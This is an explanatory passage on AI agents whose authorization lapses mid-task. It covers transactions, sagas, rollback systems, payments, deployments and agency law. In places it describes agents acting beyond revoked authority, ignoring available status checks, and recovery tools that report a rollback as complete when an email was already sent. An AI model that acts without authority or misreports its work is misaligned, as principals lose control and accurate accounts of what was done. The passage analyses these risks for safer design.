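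The difficult case arises when the coordinator fails between the two phases, or partway through the second:

| Step | Coordinator | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks both banks to prepare | Receives the request | Receives the request |
| 2 | Collects the votes | Locks account A, logs the change, votes yes | Locks account B, logs the change, votes yes |
| 3 | Logs "commit" and tells bank A | Takes €1,000 from A and releases the lock | Waits |
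| 4 | Fails before telling bank B | Has finished | Waits, with account B still locked |

Bank B is now in doubt because it has voted yes but doesn't know that bank A has committed. If bank B aborts, €1,000 will have left account A without reaching another account. But if bank A had voted no, bank B would also have heard nothing, and committing would create €1,000 that never left account A. Bank B could have abandoned the transfer on its own before voting, but now it can't safely commit or abort. It could ask bank A, but if bank A had also voted yes and heard nothing, both would have to wait.

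During a long wait, the lock also blocks the customer's other payments, so an operator at bank B may force the transaction to commit or abort. Database engineers call this a heuristic decision, which here means a guess made without the coordinator's answer. If the guess is wrong, one bank has committed and the other has aborted, and someone has to find and correct the difference by hand. The operator has the bank's authority to take that risk, whereas an agent whose authority had ended would be taking it without permission.

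An agent also makes a poor coordinator. If its authority ended between the votes and the decision, a fence at each bank would reject its next message, even an instruction to abort. Both accounts would stay locked until someone else intervened.

Sending more messages cannot remove the doubt, as the two generals problem shows. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without a reply. The second general replies but doesn't know whether the reply arrived, so he wants a confirmation, which may also get lost.

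Suppose a longer exchange guaranteed that the generals would agree. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The recipient must then attack even if the message never comes, or the plan would sometimes fail, so the last message is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without having communicated.

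Extra messages make failure less likely but never impossible. If a network loses each message independently with a probability of 10%, it loses all three copies of a message with a probability of 0.1%. The generals have to act at dawn, but two-phase commit has no such deadline. Bank B can wait until contact returns, so it never contradicts bank A, but it may wait indefinitely.

Many of the services that agents use don't support two-phase commit. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) explains that these include ordinary web services and email servers, and that software built on top of them cannot add that support.

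### Sagas

Locks are also impractical for work that takes hours or days, because everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (*Sagas*, 1987) proposed dividing such work into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga. Other work can run between these steps. The system guarantees either that all the steps finish or that compensating transactions make up for the steps that finished.

The steps are usually written as T1 to Tn and their compensations as C1 to Cn. If T4 fails after T1, T2 and T3 have run, backward recovery runs C3, C2 and then C1, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Forward recovery retries the failed step and continues to the end. Amazon Web Services' developer guidance calls these two options compensation and continuation, respectively.

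Later practice distinguished three kinds of step. Microsoft's guidance calls a step compensable if a later action can undo it. After a step called the pivot succeeds, the compensations no longer apply and the system has to finish the remaining steps. Those steps should be retriable, meaning the system can safely repeat them until they succeed.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), an early system that applied sagas to language-model agents, uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Germany, for which the agent makes five bookings in order. The prices and cancellation terms below are invented.

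| Step | Price | Compensation | Lost by cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: flight to Berlin | $900 | C1: cancel the flight | $100 |
| T2: hotel in Berlin | $600 | C2: cancel the room | Nothing before the hotel's deadline |
| T3: train to Cologne | $60 | C3: return the ticket | $10 |
| T4: hotel in Cologne | $300 | C4: cancel the room | Nothing before the hotel's deadline |
| T5: flight home | $900 | None | $900 |

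The pivot here is T5, the only booking without a refund. If the agent's authority ends after T3, both backward and forward recovery are still possible, provided that someone has the authority to carry them out. Backward recovery runs C3, C2 and C1 and costs $110. Forward recovery completes T4 and T5 and costs another $1,200.

Now suppose the flight to Berlin was a nonrefundable $700 ticket and the flight home is refundable. The pivot is then T1, so the same lapse after T3 comes after it. Cancelling the hotel and train would still lose $710 and leave the traveler with a ticket to Berlin and no trip. The usual rule is to go forward, trying other hotels and flights if the first choices are full.

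That rule was made for technical failures, in which the customer still wants the result. After a lapse, the principal may no longer want it, and the pivot shows only which steps can be undone. If a token merely expired, the traveler probably still wants the last two bookings. But if the traveler revoked the agent's authority because the conference in Cologne was cancelled, going forward would spend $1,200 more on a useless trip, and losing $710 would be better.

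Waiting for an answer can also turn a compensable step into an irreversible one. If the Berlin hotel's cancellation deadline passes in the meantime, cancelling costs up to $600 more.

The example also assumes that T3 had clearly finished. If the lapse came after the agent requested the train ticket but before the railway replied, the agent wouldn't know whether T3 had succeeded. Under Chang and Geng's rule, an agent that fails at step j runs the compensations from C(j−1) back to C1, but doesn't compensate for step j itself. It would cancel the hotel and the flight but might leave the traveler with a train ticket. The agent should first check whether the ticket exists, but that usually requires a working credential too.

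### Why an undo may not restore the past

Even a successful compensation can leave some harm in place. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse what an intruder has already done with it. If the agent emails a patient's medical record to the wrong person, the record can't be invalidated the way a password can. The recipient can be asked to delete it but may already have read it.

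Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever performs the recovery already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They used these ideas to classify 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that were not read-only, only 31 fell into the class where the earlier state can be restored exactly, while 115 fell into the most severe class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are a draft, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched it and most of the rest were more severe than the draft. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but nothing in the review suggests that the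 draft overstated the severity.

Undoing an agent's work can also erase changes that other people made later. In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and then a second writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the second writer's change. Merging the versions kept it, but could not resolve overlapping edits. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent started, but also deleted a row someone had since added. The longer an agent waits to undo its work, the more of these later changes there may be.

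### Holding actions back

An action that has not yet left the system needs no compensation. The Cordon system (Chen, Dong and colleagues, *Cordon*, 2026) therefore has an agent edit a private copy of its files and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the work is ready, Cordon checks all of it together against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy, then releases or discards all of it. If the agent's authority ended before this check, Cordon could discard the work without contacting any outside service.

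Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden result, such as deleting many files or sending out a summary based on a secret. An unprotected agent produced the result in all 45. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the risks Cordon tracks, which emerge only over several steps, so the gap would probably be smaller on a more general set. None of the workflows involved a lapse in authorization.

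In a separate test of undoing local changes, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to resume in all 15 trials. The best method using Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, succeeded in 12. It failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git did not restore.

After a crash, Cordon cannot always determine what happened, and in those cases it leaves the outcome unresolved, as bank B does. If it finds evidence that a command partly ran, it flags the transaction for human review because it cannot establish how far the command got. If a message may already have been sent, Cordon doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed.

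An agent can hold actions back only if it doesn't need their results yet. For example, it can't choose a train to Cologne without knowing when the flight lands in Berlin. Atomix, the system Mohammadi and colleagues built, therefore treats actions differently according to whether they can be undone. It makes reservations at once, so that the agent gets real confirmations, and cancels them if the task fails. But it holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is settled.

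Mohammadi and colleagues measured the benefit in 500 trials per method in which a task failed and its email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labeled | 300 |
| Atomix, with the email correctly labeled | 0 |

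Every method delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where the email was valid, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything. Two older transaction methods also scored zero, but they needed more code for each tool. The fourth row is the main warning, because the protection depends on a developer correctly recording that an email is irreversible.

Atomix was less clearly ahead at recovering from faults. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated customer-service tasks, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a saved state and repeating the steps finished 16, and the other methods finished two at most. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or neither does. If it releases one email and the second keeps failing, it can only record which went out.

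Santos-Grueiro connected CommitGate to Atomix and found that the combination refused actions whose authority had ended after an earlier check. This would stop the fourth booking of the trip but would not cancel the first three, because CommitGate does not guarantee recovery.

### Undoing actions already taken

To reverse actions that have already taken effect, the system needs a record of what the agent did and a way to undo it. SagaLLM uses a language model to work out the reversing actions, called compensations, when it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead logs each tool call as it happens. After a failure, RAC retries the call, then looks for an alternative, and finally works back through the log, running the compensation for each call. Developers can specify in advance that "cancel flight" reverses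 "book flight", or RAC can use a language model to match each action with its compensation.

Perera and colleagues tested this with a task called the "Grand Rollback". An agent had to book flights for three people, but the system always refused the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. Agents with no recovery system failed all three, even when instructed to undo failed work. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed every run.

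Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and newer models may do better. The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues had to modify its published code to make it run. Still, cancelling two flights is one of the simplest compensation tasks, and all the agents had working credentials.

A recovery system can also do too much or too little. When Perera and colleagues let SagaLLM run without limits on another task, which could not be completed, it replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. RAC can do too little, because it treats any tool for which it finds no compensation as having changed nothing. Its rollback could therefore appear complete even though an email had been sent.

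*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses to run any request it could not later undo. The same rule would stop an agent that books travel from buying a nonrefundable ticket. The system takes snapshots of the agent's local files and running programs. For a remote database, it saves the old values of the affected rows in the same transaction that changes them, then restores them in reverse order if the user or agent asks to go back. Administrative tasks took 1% to 3% longer as a result. The prototype supports remote changes only in databases, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data.

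Restoring the agent itself to an earlier point can cause new harm, because the agent loses its memory of what it has done since, while the effects of those actions remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, cites tests of five agent frameworks in which restoring a saved state led to failures including a double payment. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes recording every irreversible call in a log kept outside the agent. If the restored agent tries to make the same payment again, a language model recognizes it and returns the old reply without paying. If the recipient or amount has changed, the system blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier record.

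### Who may clean up?

A compensating action usually goes to the same service as the original action, so it normally needs authority and a working credential. If the traveler revokes the agent's access to the airline, the agent can't book another flight, but it also can't cancel the first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement, a lapse can therefore make a reversible action irreversible for the agent. The traveler can still cancel the flight if they know about it.

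Rollback after authorization lapses is largely untested. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback. It found none that measured how well a system reverses an agent's external actions after the agent's authorization has lapsed. The recovery results for Atomix, RAC and Planarian come from agents that were still authorized to act.

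Permission to book does not necessarily include permission to cancel. A cancellation can cost money, and deleting a record that the agent created can destroy what others have added to it. A principal who revokes an agent's authority because an attacker may control it would also not want it to cancel flights. The log could instead go to someone who still has authority. In its review of earlier work, *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system with a separate "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them. If such an agent had its own credentials, it could clean up after the first agent had lost access, but it would also be another powerful program to protect.

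*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that permission to compensate should be part of the original token. In its example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on an apartment and then asks the letting agency's agent to collect the application documents. That agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit.

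A plan stored with the assistant would be little help to the agency's agent, because only the token passes between the two companies. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the issuer to decide on the remedy when it creates the token, and to include the authority and instructions for that remedy in any token that allows an agent to incur a cost. This resembles a wind-down grant attached to each action. They have not tested the idea, and it would work after a revocation only if the service still accepted the cancellation part of the token while rejecting the rest.

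Undoing an action can also leave it unclear what the agent may do next. Suppose a principal lets an agent buy one laptop, and the agent orders one and then cancels. The permission may be used up, or the agent may be free to buy another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that sagas alone don't determine which is true, so the system has to record what the agent has already spent, bought and cancelled under each grant.

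Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy recovery could make developers careless. If a wrong booking is cancelled automatically, a developer has less reason to make the agent check what the user wanted. They present this effect as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They propose that every compensation should count against the reputation of the agent that made it necessary, even if the cleanup succeeded.

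No token could recover the deposit. For losses like this, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the user before it stops, with a short summary of what is finished, what is pending and what cannot be undone. The user could then choose between losing the deposit and handing over the documents, but not if they are asleep when the question arrives. Placing irreversible steps after all the critical checks, as Microsoft suggests, would avoid some of these choices. Before paying, the assistant could have asked which documents the agency required, though agencies often want the deposit first.

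## What should happen to a half-finished payment or deployment?

When an agent's authority ends partway through a batch of payments, the remaining payments can usually wait, as long as someone finds out what happened to the last one sent. A half-finished deployment can wait only if the old and new versions of the software work side by side, which developers have to arrange before the deployment begins.

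Suppose the payments agent is now paying its 100 suppliers by company card over three days. At 5 p.m. on the third day its authority ends and its token expires. It has just sent payment 41 and has not received a reply.

### How far each payment has got

A card payment has three stages. First, the supplier's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve the amount. The card industry calls this authorization, although it concerns the cardholder's funds, not the agent's authority. If the bank approves, it holds the amount, which reduces what the cardholder can spend, but no money moves yet. Next, the supplier captures the payment by asking to collect the held amount, often when it ships the goods. Finally, the payment settles when the money moves from the cardholder's bank to the supplier's, usually a day or so later.

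A card payment becomes harder to undo at each stage. Before capture, the supplier can cancel the payment and release the hold. After settlement, the supplier has to send a refund, or the cardholder has to dispute the charge.

Once a payment is authorized, the supplier captures it without the agent's token, so the supplier can still collect the money if the agent's authority ends before capture. If the supplier never captures the payment, the hold expires, often after about a week, and the buyer can spend the money again.

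The same expiry can hurt a seller. An online shop's agent might ship an order and then lose its authority before capturing the payment. If nobody at the shop captures it before the hold expires, the customer's bank may decline the late request, and the shop will have shipped the goods without being paid. A buyer's agent can often just stop at this stage, but someone has to take over from a seller's agent in time to capture the payment.

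### Finding out about payment 41

The reply may be missing because the request got lost, the payment service rejected it because the token had just expired, or the card's bank declined the payment. The payment may also have gone through and only the reply got lost, in which case sending the request again would pay the supplier twice.

Many payment services prevent double payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) It works in three steps:

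1. Before sending payment 41, the agent's program creates a key for it and saves the key.
2. When the request arrives, the service records the key, attempts the payment and stores the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and does not pay again.

The protection fails if the second request has a different key. This could happen if a language model makes up a new key for each attempt, or loses the old one when its program summarizes a long conversation. Ordinary code can create and store the keys more safely. Services also delete old keys, in some cases after about a day, so a clerk who repeats Friday's request on Monday might pay twice. A clerk who pays the same invoice again by bank transfer gets no protection, because the key works only within the service that received it.

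An agent whose authorization has lapsed shouldn't resend payment 41 to find out what happened, even with the right idempotency key. If the first request never arrived, the second could make a payment that is no longer authorized. The agent should instead look up the payment with a credential that can only read payments.

If the service finds no record of payment 41, the request may still be on its way. But if the service checks tokens when requests arrive, it will reject any that arrive after the token expires at 5 p.m., with a small allowance for clock error. Once that cutoff has passed and the service has had time to process earlier requests, a missing record is good evidence that it did not make the payment.

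By 5 p.m., payments 1 to 30 have settled, and payments 31 to 40 are authorized but not yet captured.

| Payments | State | If the agent can still read status | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Settled | Report them as paid | Report them as paid, from its own log |
| 31–40 | Authorized, not captured | Report which ones suppliers have since captured | Report that suppliers may still collect the money |
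| 41 | In doubt | Look it up and report the result | Report it as unknown, with its key, amount and time |
| 42–100 | Unsent | Send nothing and list them | Send nothing and list them |

The agent should not ask suppliers to cancel or refund the first 40 payments unless someone authorizes it to. The end of its authority does not cancel the company's debts, and its principal probably still wants those invoices paid.

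The report must also remain available after the agent stops. If the agent's program records each payment only after receiving a reply, payment 41 will be missing from the log, and a clerk may pay it again. The program should therefore record the payment and its key before sending the request, in a place the finance team can read without the agent.

### Expired and revoked mandates

Some new payment schemes give an agent a mandate, a signed permission that merchants and payment companies can check. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the payment companies.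 A user who won't be present for the purchase signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as a maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable item, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and presents them with the open ones.

An expiry time is optional in these mandates. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest time that still lets the agent finish its task, and the documentation's example mandates last one hour. If a mandate fails verification, the agent receives an error that AP2 treats as terminal. AP2 has no separate error code for an expired or revoked mandate, though the reply can include a written description.

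AP2 is stricter about missing replies. An agent that has presented a mandate may not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. If payment 41 were an AP2 purchase, the agent could not try again without that receipt. It would also be easier to find out what had happened, because the payment processor sends its signed receipt to both the agent and the user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet.

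AP2 recommends that shopping agents offer a way to manage active mandates, but it sets out no procedure for revoking a mandate the user has already signed. It also doesn't cover managing mandates through an external wallet or similar service. The user may therefore have to rely on the agent's own software to withdraw a mandate, which is awkward because AP2 otherwise treats every agent as a potential attacker.

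Under Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for proving what a user has authorized, the user's mandate lasts about 15 minutes when the user confirms a purchase in person. When the agent shops alone, the mandate lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, but the final credentials that the agent signs for each purchase last about five minutes. If the payment companies enforce that limit, a purchase whose outcome is uncertain has only a short time to go through. But the agent can keep signing new credentials until the mandate expires, so a user who changes their mind on day two of a 30-day mandate still needs a way to revoke it.

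Visa issues card tokens specific to an agent and provides functions for managing them throughout their life. In principle, a bank can use these to cut off one agent without replacing the customer's card. In Bank of America's developer guide for a service called Intelligent Commerce, the agent can cancel a "purchase intent" when the customer decides not to buy. The agent has to send this cancellation itself, as with a token revocation request. If the agent has already paid, the customer may also need a refund.

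A shared record of what a consumer has authorized could help with revocation. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* explains that a valid card credential is evidence of the ability to pay, not of authority for a particular purchase. On September 1, 2026, EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework to address this. It proposes "Intent Services" through which companies could register and look up a consumer's authorization before, during and after a transaction. If a consumer's revocation appeared in such a record, every company in the transaction could check for it, but this would protect the consumer only if they did so before releasing the money.

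### Cancel-on-disconnect

Many trading exchanges offer a feature called cancel-on-disconnect. The exchange monitors its connection to a firm, often through regular heartbeat messages, and if the connection drops, it withdraws the firm's open orders (offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted). Otherwise, other traders could accept those offers at outdated prices while the firm could not change them.

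The exchange cancels the orders itself, so the firm needs neither a connection nor a working credential. A bank could do the same for an agent by cancelling its scheduled payments when the agent's lease ran out. This would have stopped the file of 20 payments that the dismissed agent had scheduled for 3 p.m.

Cancel-on-disconnect withdraws open orders when the connection drops, but it doesn't reverse completed trades. Suppose a trading program buys 10,000 shares at $50 and places an order to sell futures contracts that would offset a fall in the price. If the connection drops before anyone accepts the second order, the exchange cancels it, and the firm still owns $500,000 of shares without that protection. A 2% fall would then cost the firm $10,000. An order may also be filled just before the exchange cancels it, so the firm has to compare its records with the exchange's when it reconnects.

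### Forty servers out of a hundred

Suppose the 100 servers in the deployment case run an online shop and share one database. The old version of the shop's software stores prices in euros and the new one stores them in cents, so the agent is also converting the prices in the database. Its authority ends when it has updated 40 servers and converted half the prices.

A €20 item now appears in the database as either 20 or 2,000. The 60 old servers charge €2,000 for items the agent has converted, and the 40 new ones charge 20 cents for items it hasn't. Developers often change large tables in batches, each in its own transaction, so that the shop can keep running. The finished batches therefore stay in place, and the database can't simply erase them as it would a single unfinished transaction.

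Holding is harmful because the shop keeps charging wrong prices. Finishing would fix the prices, but the agent would first have to convert the rest and update 60 more servers without authority. Reverting would require similar privileges and a record of which prices the agent converted, because a price of 2,000 could belong to a converted €20 item or an unconverted €2,000 sofa. The safest response is probably to close the shop until someone with authority can repair it, but the agent would need permission for that too.

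Developers can avoid this with a backward-compatible schema change, a change to the database's structure that the old software can tolerate. Here they would leave the old prices alone and add a second column:

1. Add an empty column for prices in cents, which the old software ignores.
2. Install a version on all 100 servers that writes every price change to both columns but still reads the old one.
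3. Copy the existing prices into the new column in batches.
4. Install a version that reads the new column but still writes to both.
5. Once every server reads the new column, stop writing to the old one and, some time later, delete it.

The agent can now stop at almost any point. If its authority ends after it has updated 40 servers in step 2, all 100 still read prices in euros. If it ends during step 3, one column is half filled, but no server reads it. If it ends during step 4, some servers read euros and others read cents, but both columns contain the same price.

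| Response | Prices converted in place | Second column added |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Charges wrong prices until someone intervenes | Charges correct prices |
| Revert | Needs a record of which prices the agent converted | Restores the old software and can leave the extra column |
| Finish | Charges wrong prices until all the work is done | Works, but there is no need to hurry |

The order of the steps matters. If the agent started copying prices while 60 servers still ran the old version, a later price change on one of those servers would update only the euro column. Customers would not notice yet, but someone would have to copy the prices again before any server read the new column. Deleting the old column is the only step that destroys data, and it can wait until a person has checked everything else.

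This method takes more releases than converting the prices in place. During a pause, developers also have to support two versions, and if the new version fixes a security flaw, the servers without it remain exposed.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Two well-documented failures show how mixed versions and outdated plans can cause harm, though neither involved an AI agent or began with an expired credential.

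A half-finished deployment cost Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. Knight was adding a feature to its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

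The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, so on the eighth server the flag still switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders that customers had not asked for.

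The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. The eventual loss averaged around $10 million a minute. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the old code on those servers then responded to the flag too.

The old software had been harmless for years because the orders reaching it did not carry the flag. If Knight had given the new feature its own flag, the eighth server would probably not have activated Power Peg. Restoring the old software while flagged orders kept arriving did not make it harmless again. An agent that loses its authority partway through a deployment should therefore not assume that the old version is safe to restore.

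Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders but, like cancel-on-disconnect, would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight also had a chance to prevent the losses altogether before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

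### A plan that had gone stale

Pausing a task is also risky because its plan may be out of date when work resumes. An outdated plan caused the Amazon Web Services outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

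One program regularly produced plans listing the addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied them. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. On October 19, one Enactor ran into unusual delays after this check. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The first then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second deleted.

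This removed all the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. It also blocked further automatic updates, so staff had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours, but disruption to other services lasted until the following afternoon. A fence that compared the plans' numbers at the moment of each change could have rejected the old plan.

A payments agent could make a similar mistake after a pause. When the finance director renews its authority the next morning, its list of unpaid invoices may be out of date. A clerk may have paid one by bank transfer overnight, or a supplier may have changed its account number. The agent should read each invoice again just before paying it.

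Later in the outage, the original fault caused leases to time out and credentials to expire. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and many of these leases ran out while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the backlog. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Renewing the authority of thousands of paused agents at once could fail in the same way.

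Credentials also expired on machines in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. Redshift automatically replaces such machines, but the outage had made new ones unavailable. The replacements stalled partway, leaving some customers unable to run queries, and AWS did not finish restoring their access until more than 25 hours after DynamoDB recovered. Software that responds automatically to an expired credential should therefore check that it can finish the response before it takes anything out of service.

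## What may an agent still do after its authority has ended?

A human agent whose authority has ended must normally stop doing the job, but the law sometimes requires the agent to keep protecting the principal's interests until someone else can take over. These duties mostly apply when the principal has died or can no longer make decisions. They give the agent much less freedom to act when the principal has deliberately withdrawn the agent's authority.

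### When a human agent's authority ends

US courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the country's agency law. Under its rules, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action, based on what the principal has communicated. A principal can revoke this authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. Both revocation and the death of an individual principal end the authority only when the agent has notice.

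Suppose the finance director employs a human bookkeeper and dismisses her by email at noon. She makes a payment at 12:20 and reads the email at 12:40. The payment was within her authority, even though the director had already dismissed her. Deliberately avoiding her inbox would not help her, because in US law a person has notice of a fact they have reason to know. By this standard, the models in Santos-Grueiro's tests that had a status tool and didn't query it would have a weaker excuse than those that had no way to find out whether their authority had ended.

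Authority can also end without any message. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An agent booking hotels for a conference should stop if it reads that the organizers have cancelled the event, even if its token still works. The rule is stricter for companies than for individuals. When a company ceases to exist or begins a process that will end its existence, its agent's authority ends unless other law provides otherwise, and the rule doesn't mention notice. Many AI agents work for companies, so they could lose their authority this way without any sign of it.

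Other legal systems also protect agents who don't know their authority has ended. lawx.in's *Section 208 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* includes an example in which A sends a letter revoking B's authority to sell some goods, but B sells them before the letter arrives. The sale binds A, and B earns the agreed 5% commission. In France, an agent's acts are valid if the agent didn't know the mandate had ended, according to French Business Law's *Article 2008 of the French Civil Code*.

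These rules protect the agent, but the people who deal with the agent also need to know that its authority has ended. Under the Restatement, an agent's "apparent authority" to bind the principal continues after actual authority ends, for as long as a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent still has permission. In the Indian act's second example, A tells B by letter to sell some cotton, then revokes the instruction in a second letter. After receiving the second letter, B sells the cotton to C, who knows only about the first. B runs off with C's money, but the payment still binds A.

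A bank that receives a valid token from a dismissed agent may be in C's position, so the company may have to bear the loss even though the agent had no right to make the payment. A principal who revokes authority therefore needs to notify both the agent and every service that might rely on the old permission. In law, notifying a service ends its grounds for relying on that permission, much as raising a fence in software makes the service reject old tokens.

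### Duties to protect what the agent was looking after

In India, an agent whose principal dies or becomes of unsound mind must take "all reasonable steps for the protection and preservation of the interests entrusted to him", according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 209 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872*. The agent acts on behalf of the principal's representatives, such as heirs.

In France, an agent who had begun a task before the principal died must finish it if delay would be dangerous ("péril en la demeure") (French Business Law, *Article 1991 of the French Civil Code*). German law presumes that a mandate survives the principal's death or incapacity. If the mandate does end and delay would be dangerous, the agent must continue until the heir or legal representative can make other arrangements (LawEuro, *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*). The law treats the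 mandate as continuing to that extent, so the agent isn't acting without permission. Switzerland has a similar rule that also covers bankruptcy (droit-bilingue.ch, *The Code of Obligations*, 1911).

| Country | What triggers the duty | What the agent must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The principal dies or becomes of unsound mind | Take reasonable steps to protect what the principal entrusted to the agent | Section 209 sets no end |
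| France | The principal dies and delay is dangerous | Finish what the agent had begun | On completion |
| Germany | Death or incapacity ends the mandate and delay is dangerous | Continue the transaction | When the heir or legal representative can make other arrangements |
| Switzerland | Death, incapacity or bankruptcy ends the mandate and this endangers the principal's interests | Continue the business | When the principal, an heir or a representative can take over |

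These differences would matter for the online shop that was charging wrong prices because an agent had converted only half of them. If the shop's owner died partway through the conversion, a human agent in France would probably have to finish it. One in India might satisfy the duty by closing the shop. One in Germany would have to continue only until the heirs could hire someone else. The Indian duty to preserve is the easiest to apply to software, because closing a shop takes far fewer permissions than converting its prices. Of the four rules, only the Swiss one expressly covers a principal's bankruptcy, which an AI agent is more likely to encounter than a principal's death.

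None of these duties arises when a principal revokes the agent's authority. A living principal can decide what should happen next, and may have revoked the authority because the agent was causing the damage. The Restatement instead requires the agent to act only within its actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. If the finance director tells the bookkeeper to stop, the bookkeeper can warn that payment 60 is unresolved but can't make another payment to resolve it.

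German law also allows an unpaid agent to quit at any time, but the agent must normally do so in a way that lets the principal make other arrangements. An agent who quits too early without a compelling reason owes compensation for the resulting damage. If the agent's death ends the mandate, the agent's heir must tell the principal and, where delay is dangerous, temporarily continue the work. Similarly, when a company switches off an AI agent's server, somebody has to know what the agent left unfinished.

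A principal could usually revoke a wind-down grant along with the agent's other powers, and would want to if they suspected that an attacker controlled the agent. US law makes an exception for a "power given as security", which protects the holder's own interest or a third party's. For example, a borrower who gives a lender the power to sell a pledged asset if the loan isn't repaid can't normally revoke that power. A wind-down grant usually protects the principal, so it would not qualify for the exception.

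### Helping without being asked

English law sometimes lets a person act for someone else in an emergency without permission, under a doctrine called agency of necessity. The emergency must be real, and the person acting must be unable in practice to get the other person's instructions, act in good faith for the other person's benefit, and take only reasonable action.

In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company was carrying a trader's tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship, and a rail strike held up the unloading. When the company found that some of the tomatoes had gone bad, it sold the load locally without contacting the trader. The court held the company liable because it could have asked him first, even though it may well have been right that the tomatoes would not survive the journey.

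An AI agent would often fail the same test. A payments agent that has missed three heartbeats over 40 seconds can't yet claim that the finance director is unreachable, especially if it hasn't tried the director's phone number. The doctrine also does little to justify disobeying an order, because an owner who has said not to sell the tomatoes has given instructions, even if they are bad.

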